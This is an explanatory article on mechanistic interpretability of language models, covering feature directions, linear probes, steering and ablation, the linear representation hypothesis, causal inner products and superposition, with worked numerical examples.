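# Features as directions in a language model's activation space: what counts as a feature, and why features overlap

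## Activation vectors, directions and how a concept is read from them

A feature is a property of the input that a language model represents internally. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of the text being in French. The representation develops without being programmed, as training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, until the model predicts text well. Interpretability researchers then look inside the model for something that tracks French, and often find a direction in a space of many dimensions. The geometry is mostly school geometry, but people who agree on all of it still disagree about whether finding such a direction amounts to finding a feature, and about why the directions for different concepts overlap.

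### From text to vectors

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, which is the same for "apple" whether the text is about fruit or computers. It then revises these lists in a sequence of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "apple" can reflect the word "computer" a few words before it. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block works on each token's list separately.

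Both blocks add their results to the list rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting list plus the output of every layer so far. Leaving aside a rescaling step, layers "read" from it by taking weighted sums of its entries and "write" to it by addition. The list has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, one more round of weighted sums turns it into scores for the next token.

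An activation vector is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. A 20-token sentence in a 50-layer model therefore produces 1,000 vectors in the residual stream alone, so a researcher comparing whole sentences has to choose which vectors to use. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using the vector at the closing punctuation mark. They had found that swapping the vectors around that position between a true statement and a false one shifted the model's answer.

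### Reading, adding and removing a direction

A list of three numbers represents a point in ordinary space, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of 5,000 numbers does the same in 5,000 dimensions, and the arithmetic is no different. A direction is an arrow of length 1 in this activation space. Multiplying an activation vector and a direction entry by entry and adding up the products gives their dot product, or the reading for short, which measures how far the vector lies along that direction.

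Suppose a model's activation space has only three dimensions, and its direction for French is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A French sentence produces the activation vector (2, 1, 5), and its reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0. An English sentence produces (−1, 0.5, 5), and its reading is −0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = −0.2. A threshold of 1 classifies both sentences correctly. The third entry, which might represent the topic, is the largest in both vectors but doesn't affect either reading because the French direction has a zero there.

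The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them. For the French sentence it is 2.0 / 5.48, or about 0.37, which is low because most of that vector's length comes from its third entry. Researchers mainly use the cosine to compare directions with each other. Directions at right angles have a cosine of 0, so moving along one doesn't change the reading on the other. If the invented model also has a direction for formal writing, at (1, 0, 0), its cosine with the French direction is 0.6, so the two overlap. A vector of length 3 along the formal direction then has a reading of 1.8 on the French direction, which passes the threshold and falsely indicates French.

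Several directions together span a subspace, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. The French and formality directions span the plane of all vectors (a, b, 0). Subspaces matter because layers share the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one layer can send information to another through a subspace that the layers in between leave unchanged. A single attention head, one of several units working in parallel in an attention block, often uses a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions.

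Steering, unlike reading, changes the model's activations. While the model runs, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector, and the later layers continue from the result. Adding v once to the English sentence's vector gives (−0.4, 1.3, 5) and raises the reading by 1, from −0.2 to 0.8. Adding it 2.2 times gives (0.32, 2.26, 5), which has a reading of 2.0, the same as the French sentence, although the two vectors still differ. If steering works, the model now writes French or is at least more likely to.

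Directional ablation does the opposite. It subtracts whatever part of the vector lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (x · v) v

For the French sentence this is (2, 1, 5) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5), and the new reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. *From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent facts, applies the formula at every layer and every token position. If the subtraction were done at only one layer, later layers could add the direction back. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does the same at every layer. As a control, it also ablates a random direction and checks that the behavior under study does not change in the same way.

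Ablating v from the English sentence gives (−0.88, 0.66, 5), which also has a reading of 0 on French. The two ablated vectors still differ clearly along (0.8, −0.6, 0), a direction at right angles to v, where the French sentence now has a reading of 1.0 and the English one −1.1. A reading of 0 along v therefore does not guarantee that ablation has removed everything in the vector that goes with the concept. In the experiments of *From Behavior to Mechanism*, some instances of the behavior survived ablation.

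### Where the directions come from

To find v in practice, a researcher starts by collecting labelled text, here French and English sentences, running it through the model, and recording the activation vectors at one layer.

The simplest method, the difference of means, subtracts the average English vector from the average French vector and rescales the result to length 1. It needs many sentences because any two sentences differ in many ways besides their language. With only the two from the example, the difference is (3, 0.5, 0), whose cosine with the French direction is only 0.72. Averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels differences unrelated to the label, but not those correlated with it. If all the French sentences come from parliamentary debates and the English ones from chat logs, the direction will partly reflect the difference between debates and chat.

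The other common method is a linear probe, a classifier trained to predict the label from the activation vector x. It computes w · x + b, a weighted sum plus a constant, and converts the result to a probability. Training adjusts w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The probe places a flat boundary between the two groups, and w is the vector perpendicular to it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses this vector as the direction for truth. Alain and Bengio introduced such probes for image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that the classes became easier to separate with a flat boundary at each deeper layer. A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, whatever the network contains, so researchers test it on text it has not seen. Some also train a second probe on randomized labels,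 one of several baselines that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

The difference of means and a trained probe can return different directions. Marks and Tegmark explain why, and the invented model provides a numerical example. Suppose every French sentence contains 2 units of the French direction and every English one contains 0, while the amount of formality varies between −3 and 3 in both groups alike. Averaging cancels the formality, so the difference of means is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is the French direction once rescaled. A standard probe (logistic regression, trained to convergence) gives (0, 1, 0) instead, which is at right angles to formality. This direction is better for detecting French, because every French sentence reads 1.6 on it and every English one reads 0. Readings along the French direction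 itself overlap, running from 0.2 to 3.8 for French and from −1.8 to 1.8 for English. But the probe's direction is worse for steering, because it equals 1.25 times French minus 0.75 times formal, so adding it makes the text less formal as well as more French.

So the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for writing it, even when the concept has one good direction of its own. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It compared the difference of means with the probe on 500 concepts, using 144 training examples per concept. The two methods were about equally good at detecting concepts. The chance that a text with the concept scored higher than a text without it averaged 0.942 for the difference of means and 0.940 for the probe. The difference of means was better at steering. A second language model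 graded the steered text from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on presence of the concept, and the combined scores averaged 0.239 for the difference of means and 0.098 for the probe. The gap fits the argument about tilted probes, though it could have other causes. Both steering scores are poor, since simply asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

The methods also differ in how stable their directions are when samples are small. *From Behavior to Mechanism* split its examples in half and computed a direction from each half. The two differences of means had a cosine of 0.82. A method that fits the direction under a penalty on large weights separated new examples about equally well, but its two directions had a cosine of only 0.29. Good separation is evidently weak evidence that one has found *the* direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering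 Vectors in Language Models*, tested the difference of means on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Seven styles of training prompt gave clearly different directions for the same behavior, and these steered about equally well. The effect of steering also varied a good deal from one question to the next. It was more dependable where the two groups of activation vectors lay well apart along the line between their means.

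### A neuron is a direction too

There is one set of directions that nobody has to compute from labelled text, because the architecture supplies it. Inside an MLP block the computation passes through a wider hidden space, typically with four times as many dimensions as the residual stream. Each hidden unit there is a neuron. A neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own fixed input vector and passes the result through a nonlinear function, in the simplest case one that turns negative numbers into 0. What comes out is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by that activation and adds it to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues write the whole block as a sum, with n for the activations and w for the output vectors:

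MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

A neuron therefore corresponds to a direction in both the hidden space and the residual stream. Its activation is the dot product of the hidden vector with (0, …, 0, 1, 0, …, 0), which points along one coordinate axis. In the residual stream, the neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector. Suppose a neuron in the invented model has the output vector (0.3, 0.4, 0). With an activation of 3, it adds (0.9, 1.2, 0) and raises the French reading by 1.5, as a researcher does when steering. Elhage and colleagues also noticed neurons whose output vector points nearly opposite to their input vector, and suggest that these may delete information from the residual stream, much as ablation does.

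The axes of the hidden space are special because the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the space would change what the function does. In theory, the residual stream has no special axes, because one could rotate all of it, adjust every weight that touches it, and have a model that behaves identically. (A March 2023 note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of interpretability papers, points to later work at odds with that theory.) Having special axes in the hidden space encourages features to line up with neurons during training but does not guarantee it, and many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

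### When does a direction count as a feature?

Any direction, even a random one, gives a reading for every sentence, and with enough labelled text one can find a direction that tracks almost any property reflected in the model's activation vectors. Most researchers therefore think that tracking a property is not enough to show that a direction represents it. Levine warns that a probe that predicts a property may only be correlated with it, and that showing that the network uses the direction takes an intervention. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also ask for specificity. A direction that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might represent bridges or famous landmarks in general, so someone has to check that it responds most strongly to that bridge only.

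The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which does not seem to be a feature in the way that "cat" and "car" do. The second, a property that people understand, would exclude anything a network might discover, in chemistry for example, that no one yet has a concept for. They loosely adopt the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular.

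Researchers currently give five answers to the question of what counts as a feature. The most direct is that a feature is a concept with its own direction, which can be used both to read the concept and to steer the model. Another is that features far outnumber dimensions and share the space by superposition, meaning that their directions are not at right angles. Finding them then takes a tool such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activation vectors from a large learned set of directions. Some researchers hold that certain features, such as the days of the week, are circles or curves in a subspace, and that any single direction captures only part of such a feature. Others think the search for new directions is largely unnecessary because single neurons, analyzed properly, are already the features. Still others deny that a model has one correct list of features. They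 think several lists, coarser or finer, can describe the same activation vectors about equally well, and that the choice depends on the list's purpose.

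## The view that a feature is a concept with its own direction

The idea that concepts are directions is older than today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig studied word embeddings, in which a network stores one fixed vector per word, and found that adding and subtracting these vectors often gave meaningful results. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landed close to "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" was therefore about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", and it looked like a direction for gender.

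In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues generalized from findings like these to the claim that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. A large share of these papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear probe or a steering vector.

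The claim has two parts. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation vector in terms of separate features, each of which has a meaning that doesn't depend on the values of the others. Linearity means that each feature has a fixed direction W, and that the model represents several features at once by adding them up, each in its own amount a:

x = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + a₃W₃ + …

A model can use any amount of nonlinear computation to detect that a text is French, as long as it represents the result linearly, as a multiple of one direction.

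Which properties get a direction depends on how we define a feature. Elhage and colleagues loosely define features in terms of the neurons of a large enough network, and add that it is probably important not to settle on a definition too early. Their definition comes from vision models, where neurons that detect curves appear in one network after another.

### Some features or all of them

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes the weak claim that a network represents some or many of the features it uses as directions from the strong claim that it represents all or the vast majority of them this way. Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one speculative. Finding many directions is poor evidence that no other kinds of feature exist, especially when the search method can only find directions.

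The difference matters for safety because one proposal is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. A complete list of directions would be enough for this only if the strong claim is true. Smith doubts that it is, partly because a system can have knowledge that isn't stored anywhere in particular, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit knowledge. For example, a chess program may always move its knights correctly because of many small circuits and rules of thumb, none of which represents the rule for knights. Smith also objects that the definition in terms of neurons assumes much of what is in dispute, because it makes sense only if the world divides into definite properties and a large enough network gives each one its own neuron.

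The strong claim has counterexamples. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Lee and colleagues cite a study of recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads text one token at a time, in which token positions lay in concentric layers. But the strong claim can still be defended. Elhage and colleagues remark that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and that one can often redescribe a nonlinear representation as a linear one with stranger features. The weak claim is even harder to refute, because it covers only "some" features, and a defender can reply that any feature without a direction isn't one of them.

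### What it means for a concept to have a direction

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noticed that people use "linear representation" in at least three senses. In the subspace sense, pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ in the same direction. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept from an activation vector. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. A direction can fit one sense without fitting another, as with the probe that detected French well but made the text less formal when used for steering.

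Park and colleagues prove that the three senses are connected, at least in the last layer. They define a concept as anything that can vary while the rest stays fixed. Two concepts are "causally separable" if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because they can't vary independently.

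The last layer is a convenient place for proofs because so little happens after it. The model has a fixed vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, the token's unembedding vector. It takes the dot product of each one with the final activation vector λ and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which makes P(y) proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). The log of the ratio of two probabilities is then a difference of two scores:

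log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If all the gender pairs differ by multiples of one direction, the reading on that direction gives the log-odds of the female word over the male one, up to a scale that depends on the pair. The subspace sense therefore implies the measurement sense. Computing the direction from word pairs also avoids a problem with trained probes. If the French text in a training set is mostly about men, a probe for gender may pick up the correlation between language and gender.

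Steering generally requires a different direction. Suppose a model has only two dimensions and four words, with the unembedding vectors below. The step from the male word to the female word is (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both genders. The final activation vector is (2, −3), which makes "queen" the most likely next word.

| Word | Unembedding vector | Score at (2, −3) | Score after adding (1, 0) | Score after adding (1, −1) |
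|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| roi | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Adding the gender step itself, (1, 0), raises the female words by 1 relative to the male ones. But it also raises the French words by 1 relative to the English ones, so "reine" is now as likely as "queen". Adding (1, −1) instead has the same effect on gender and none on language, because its dot product with the French step is 1 − 1 = 0. Park and colleagues show that, in general, the right vector for steering a concept has a positive dot product with the concept's own step and a dot product of 0 with the step of every causally separable concept.

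Each concept therefore has one direction for reading and another for steering. What unites them is a different way of measuring angles. The dot product is one example of an inner product, a rule that takes two vectors to a number and so defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues look for a "causal inner product", under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. In the example, this rule works:

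⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ − a₁b₂ − a₂b₁ + 2a₂b₂

This inner product of the gender step (1, 0) and the French step (1, 1) is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. It also converts reading directions into steering directions. The inner product of any vector b with the gender step is b₁ − b₂, the ordinary dot product of b with (1, −1), which is the vector that steered cleanly.

Nobody can write down the steps for all the concepts in a real model, so Park and colleagues estimate the rule from the vocabulary. They assume that knowing the language of a randomly drawn vocabulary word tells you almost nothing about its gender, and likewise for other separable concepts. Under this assumption, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors gives one causal inner product. The covariance matrix records how much the vectors' entries vary and vary together. Applied to the four words above, this method gives exactly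 the rule shown, times 4. Other causal inner products are possible because the argument leaves one free scale per dimension. Park and colleagues set all the scales to 1 for simplicity and say they have no principle for the choice.

In its strongest form, the view is that a single vector, under the right inner product, can be used both to predict a concept and to control it. This is also practical, because the vector can be estimated from word pairs, which are easier to collect than pairs of prompts that differ in exactly one concept.

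Park and colleagues tested this view on Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, which has a 4,096-dimensional activation space. They used word pairs for 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, country and capital, gender, and four pairs of languages. For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the vectors for a pair's two words lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". The French-to-Spanish direction separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, but the gender direction did not. When Park and colleagues steered toward "female" after the words "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the same steering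 made "woman" the most likely next word and "queen" the second most likely.

The steering results depend on the word vectors more than they may appear to. The scores are just dot products of the last layer's output with the unembedding vectors, so those vectors alone determine the change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king", which is the same for every prompt. The experiment confirms that the geometry of the vocabulary is regular, but it can't show whether the earlier layers compute anything with a gender direction.

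### Overlap depends on how one measures angles

The gender and French steps in the example have a cosine of 0.71 under the ordinary dot product and 0 under the causal one. Training doesn't settle which is correct. If we replace every unembedding vector (u, v) with (u − v, v), and every final activation vector (p, q) with (p, p + q), the four words sit at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square, and the activation vector (2, −3) becomes (2, −1). The scores are still 0, 2, −1 and 1. The two models make identical predictions for any input, so they have the same training loss. But in the second model the gender and French steps are at right angles, and the steering vector for gender changes from (1, −1) to (1, 0), the same as the gender step.

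The same is true of any invertible linear change that the other side compensates for. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this on small image networks. In one trained to recognize handwritten digits, such a change left all the predictions unchanged but shifted the cosine between pairs of hidden vectors by 0.13 on average. The sets of ten nearest neighbors before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 would mean the sets were identical.

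Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort the usual measurements by how much they depend on the coordinates. The dimension of a subspace, and whether two subspaces intersect, stay the same under every invertible linear change of coordinates. Cosines stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and lengths change even under rescaling. They also point out that a probe's weights and a steering vector change in different ways when the coordinates change, although a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Taking the cosine between the two, as many researchers do, therefore assumes an inner product. Directional ablation does too, because the part of a vector that lies along a direction depends on the inner product.

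Whether features overlap can depend on the inner product used to measure the angles between their directions. If the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others, some inner product puts them all at right angles. If there are more directions than dimensions, no inner product can do this, so some of them must overlap.

One reasonable reply is that a trained model is one particular set of weights, and the angles in it are facts about that set, even if other weights might have computed the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this but add that a researcher who wants to make a more general claim should show that the angles come out the same when the model is trained again, which few do. How much the angles can change without changing the function also depends on the part of the model. Inside an attention head, the model compares query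 and key vectors by their dot product, and any invertible change to the queries can be undone in the keys. The function that the model computes therefore doesn't determine the cosines between keys. This particular freedom doesn't apply to the residual stream.

In practice, the ordinary dot product sometimes works well. Park and colleagues were surprised to find that, in LLaMA-2, the directions of most causally separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under it, though the causal inner product did better. For example, the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary dot product, but much less under the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not capture the relations between concepts at all, while the causal inner product still did. Park and colleagues suggest that the ordinary dot product may fail there because Gemma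 uses the same vectors to represent input words and to score possible output words.

### Random directions are nearly at right angles too

It is unsurprising that unrelated concepts are almost orthogonal, because almost any two directions are in high dimensions. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. That is 0.58 in three dimensions, but 1/64, or about 0.016, in the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2. Two directions there would have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03 about 95% of the time even if they were random and had no meaning.

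In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) raise this objection to Park and colleagues' work, including their later work on hierarchies of concepts. They found the reported geometry practically everywhere, including where it should not be. The causal inner product adds to the concern because using it amounts to rescaling the space until the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. Lee and colleagues report that Golechha and colleagues also showed that such rescaling can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability.

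So we would expect a cosine near 0 between gender and language whether or not the theory is true. Cosines far from 0 look more informative. In LLaMA-2, the directions for verb forms overlap with each other, and so do those for language pairs, which chance wouldn't produce. But part of this overlap may come from how the directions are made. If a, b and c are random vectors of equal length in a high-dimensional space, a − c and b − c have a cosine of about 0.5 because both contain c. Similarly, the directions from "add" to "adds" and from "add" to "adding" share the word "add". Park and colleagues note that English-to-French overlaps with the two other language pairs that include French, but hardly at all with German-to-Spanish.

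This removes one kind of evidence for the view but does not refute it. The parallel word pairs still support it, since random steps in 4,096 dimensions would not be parallel. Yao and colleagues also see some progress in the dispute, because both sides can now argue about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality.

### Why training might produce directions

Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are the natural format for a network built mostly from weighted sums. A neuron takes a dot product with its input, so it can detect a feature stored as a direction in one step. Recovering a feature stored in some other way would take several layers. They also suggest that separate directions help a network generalize, because what it learns about one feature carries over to new combinations of features.

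The softmax formula gives a more specific reason for the parallel steps. Suppose that in every context the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal those of "reine" over "roi", because the context affects the choice of gender in the same way in both languages. Each log-odds is the dot product of the activation vector λ with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. If the activation vectors span the whole space, two differences that have the same dot product with all of them must be equal. The parallel steps then follow from regularities in the text together with the form of the last layer. In practice the steps are only roughly parallel, because the log-odds are only roughly equal.

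*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang et al., 2024) develops a theory along these lines, using a mathematical model of text in which hidden concepts give rise to both the context and the next token. In this theory, the usual training objective and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together promote linear representations. The objective, softmax with cross-entropy, penalizes the language model for giving the correct next token a low probability. Gradient descent tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. This tendency can also push independent concepts toward right angles under the ordinary dot product. That might explain what Park and colleagues saw in LLaMA-2, although Gemma-2B shows that independent concepts don't always end up at right angles.

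Whether a relation takes a linear form also seems to depend on the training data. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and colleagues (2025) on two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, that tested whether one linear formula could turn the middle-layer vector for a subject, such as a country, into the final vector for the related object, such as its capital. The formula tended to work when the two had often appeared together in the training text, as countries and capitals do, and to fail for rarer pairs such as companies and their CEOs. Earlier work had found that models can be accurate on both relations, so a model can use a fact that has no linear form. The link with frequency is only a correlation so far. It also concerns a looser kind of linearity than adding a fixed vector, because the formula multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix.

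### The theory covers the last layer and the evidence comes from the middle

The proofs of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues both rest on the softmax formula, which applies only immediately before the output. Most researchers mean something different by the linear representation hypothesis. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), for instance, states it as a claim about intermediate layers.

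Experiments also work best in the middle layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues collected, probing and steering for sentiment worked best in the middle layers and got worse toward the end. Information about time and place peaked about halfway through the network. A study of hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and similar behaviors in a 28-layer model found that the 15th layer was best. But the known nonlinear representations come most often from the last layer, where they should be least likely according to the theory.

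Lee and colleagues call this an open problem, but they offer a link between the three senses that holds at any layer. If adding a vector v to the activation vector for "king" gives roughly the one for "queen", the rest of the model will continue as though the word had been "queen". The reading along v also goes up, as it does whenever v is added, even if v is random. This is correct, but it assumes that such a v exists and doesn't explain why it should.

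### The same vectors can pass one test and fail another

Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no depiction of the board. Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Lee and colleagues recount, trained linear probes to read from its activation vectors whether a square held a black or a white piece. These probes were only 62 to 75% accurate. Linear probes trained to read whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers, so the poor results for color did not show that the model stores the board in a nonlinear way.

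Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white", so the two descriptions carry the same information. But a linear probe can't make that conversion. Suppose +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 stands for black to move and −1 for white. The color of the piece is then the product of the two numbers, and no weighted sum of them equals their product in every case. A model can therefore have one direction for "mine" and another for whose turn it is, and a linear probe for "black" will still fail. The researchers had probed for color because it is natural to a person watching the game, but the model had learned "mine" and "yours", which are natural for predicting the next move. A failed probe may therefore only mean that it tested for the wrong concept.

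The choice of test data can matter as much. A typical question in an analogy test is "man is to king as woman is to what?", and the answer is correct if the right word's vector is the closest to king − man + woman. GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, reportedly scored 75% on one such test. It scored below 30% on a larger test with a wider range of relations, which Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. Park and colleagues took 22 of their 27 concepts from a version of that larger test and used only words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2, so their result of 26 out of 27 is not an estimate for concepts in general.

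### Steering works unevenly

Adding a concept's direction often has different effects on different inputs, though the effect should be much the same if the concept has only one direction. Braun reviews earlier work in which steering did nothing on some examples, had the opposite of the intended effect on others, and failed altogether for certain behaviors. In Braun's own experiments, on the chat version of LLaMA-2 7B, the steering vector was the average of the differences from individual training examples, and it steered more reliably when those differences agreed more closely with the average. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates well how the model represents the behavior. This fits the weak claim and counts against the strong one, though "behavior" is a loose category, and some of the 36 behaviors may not be single concepts.

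Successful steering doesn't guarantee that the direction is the concept's own. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested steering vectors for 950 concepts in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, using four steering methods at five layers. Shukla broke each vector down into the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and checked whether the latent for the matching concept was among the top 20. It was at most 0.4% of the time, not significantly better than chance. This could mean that the steering vectors don't represent their concepts, that the SAE latents don't, or that the latents are mislabeled.

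### A version of the hypothesis that can fail

Lee and colleagues conclude that the question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no answer as posed. They instead ask about one feature at a time, after specifying the model, the layer or other location, the feature, and the data. They also separate two claims that researchers often conflate. The first is that the model forms a linear representation of the feature, meaning that there is some matrix W and constant b for which the prediction W · h + b, computed from the activation vector h, has an average error on the data below a stated tolerance. The second is that the model uses the representation, meaning that a specified change to h produces the matching change in the model's output.

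For example, under this definition, the fourth layer of Othello-GPT has a linear representation of "mine or yours" but not of "black or white", given a particular set of games and a tolerance of, say, 2% error. Neither result shows that the model uses the board to choose its moves, which would require an intervention to test.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make a similar distinction, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example. A successful probe shows that one can decode refusal from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both the activation vector and the refusal. A successful intervention shows that changing the vector changes refusal under the conditions tested, but this isn't enough to call the direction *the*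 mechanism of refusal, or to expect it to work against new ways of tricking the model.

One drawback of the stricter definition is that a positive result holds only for one model on one dataset, and as Lee and colleagues say, models go out of date while people are still studying them. Even a thousand such results would not establish a law about neural networks unless someone could also explain why some combinations of model and dataset pass and others fail, and so far nobody can. Researchers also choose the tolerance, and a loose one will let many features through. A failure does not mean that the information is missing, because a nonlinear probe may still find it. In a 2021 study by White and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues cite, a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes in several languages.

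The definition is also looser in one way than the view it is meant to make precise. The researcher can specify any intervention, so the direction used to read a feature and the change used to show that the model uses it may be unrelated. A feature could therefore satisfy both parts of the definition without having its own direction in Park and colleagues' sense, which requires the two to match under a single inner product. Nobody has yet worked out what that inner product would be in the middle layers, where most of the evidence is.

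## The view that features outnumber dimensions and share space

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other. If every concept has its own direction, a model of that width can represent more than 4,096 concepts only if some directions overlap. A model that can discuss the chemical elements, the kings of France and errors in Python code seems to need more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues therefore propose that directions do overlap, so that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. They call this superposition. Under this proposal, an activation vector is still a sum of feature directions, but those directions are not all at right angles to each other.

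Features that share space interfere with each other, because an active feature raises or lowers the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own, as formality did with French in the three-dimensional example. Supporters of the view think that models can tolerate this interference for two reasons. First, random directions in high dimensions are nearly at right angles. This fact weakened some of the evidence for the previous view, but it helps here because the number of directions that fit with all their cosines below a small limit grows exponentially with the dimension. Second, features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. For example, most text is not in Korean, does not mention Abraham Lincoln and contains no DNA sequences.

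How reliably overlapping features can be read depends heavily on sparsity, meaning how few are active at once. Suppose a model gives a million features random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and each active feature has a strength of 1. Each active feature then shifts the reading of any other by about 1/64, up or down. With 20 active features, these errors partly cancel and typically total 0.07, so an absent feature would almost never pass a threshold of 0.5. With 100 active features, the typical error is 0.16, and about 700 absent features would pass, far more than the 100 that are present.

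### A network small enough to inspect

To find out whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues built a toy model. Its input x is a list of n invented features. Each one is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

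The matrix W has one column per feature, and the column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i. So h is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature, just as in the linear representation hypothesis. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every direction, which gives one reading per feature. The bias b then adds a constant to each reading, and the ReLU turns negative results into 0. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error

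L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

over many inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. In a language model, it would correspond roughly to how much a feature helps in predicting text.

The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The network can reserve the dimension for one feature and always output the average value for the other, or it can store the two in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and h = x₁ − x₂. If only x₁ is active, the reading for x₂ is −x₁, which the ReLU turns into the correct value of 0. Errors occur only when both features are active. Without a bias, the average loss from sharing is p²/3, compared with p/3 − p²/4 for reserving the dimension. Sharing is therefore better if each feature is active less than 4/7 of the time (about 57%). At p = 0.1, the loss from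 sharing is about one ninth as large.

Without the ReLU, the reading of −x₁ would remain as an error whenever x₁ was active, and sharing would have no net benefit at any sparsity. Sharing does not help larger linear networks either, and their best solution is to store the m most important features at right angles and ignore the rest.

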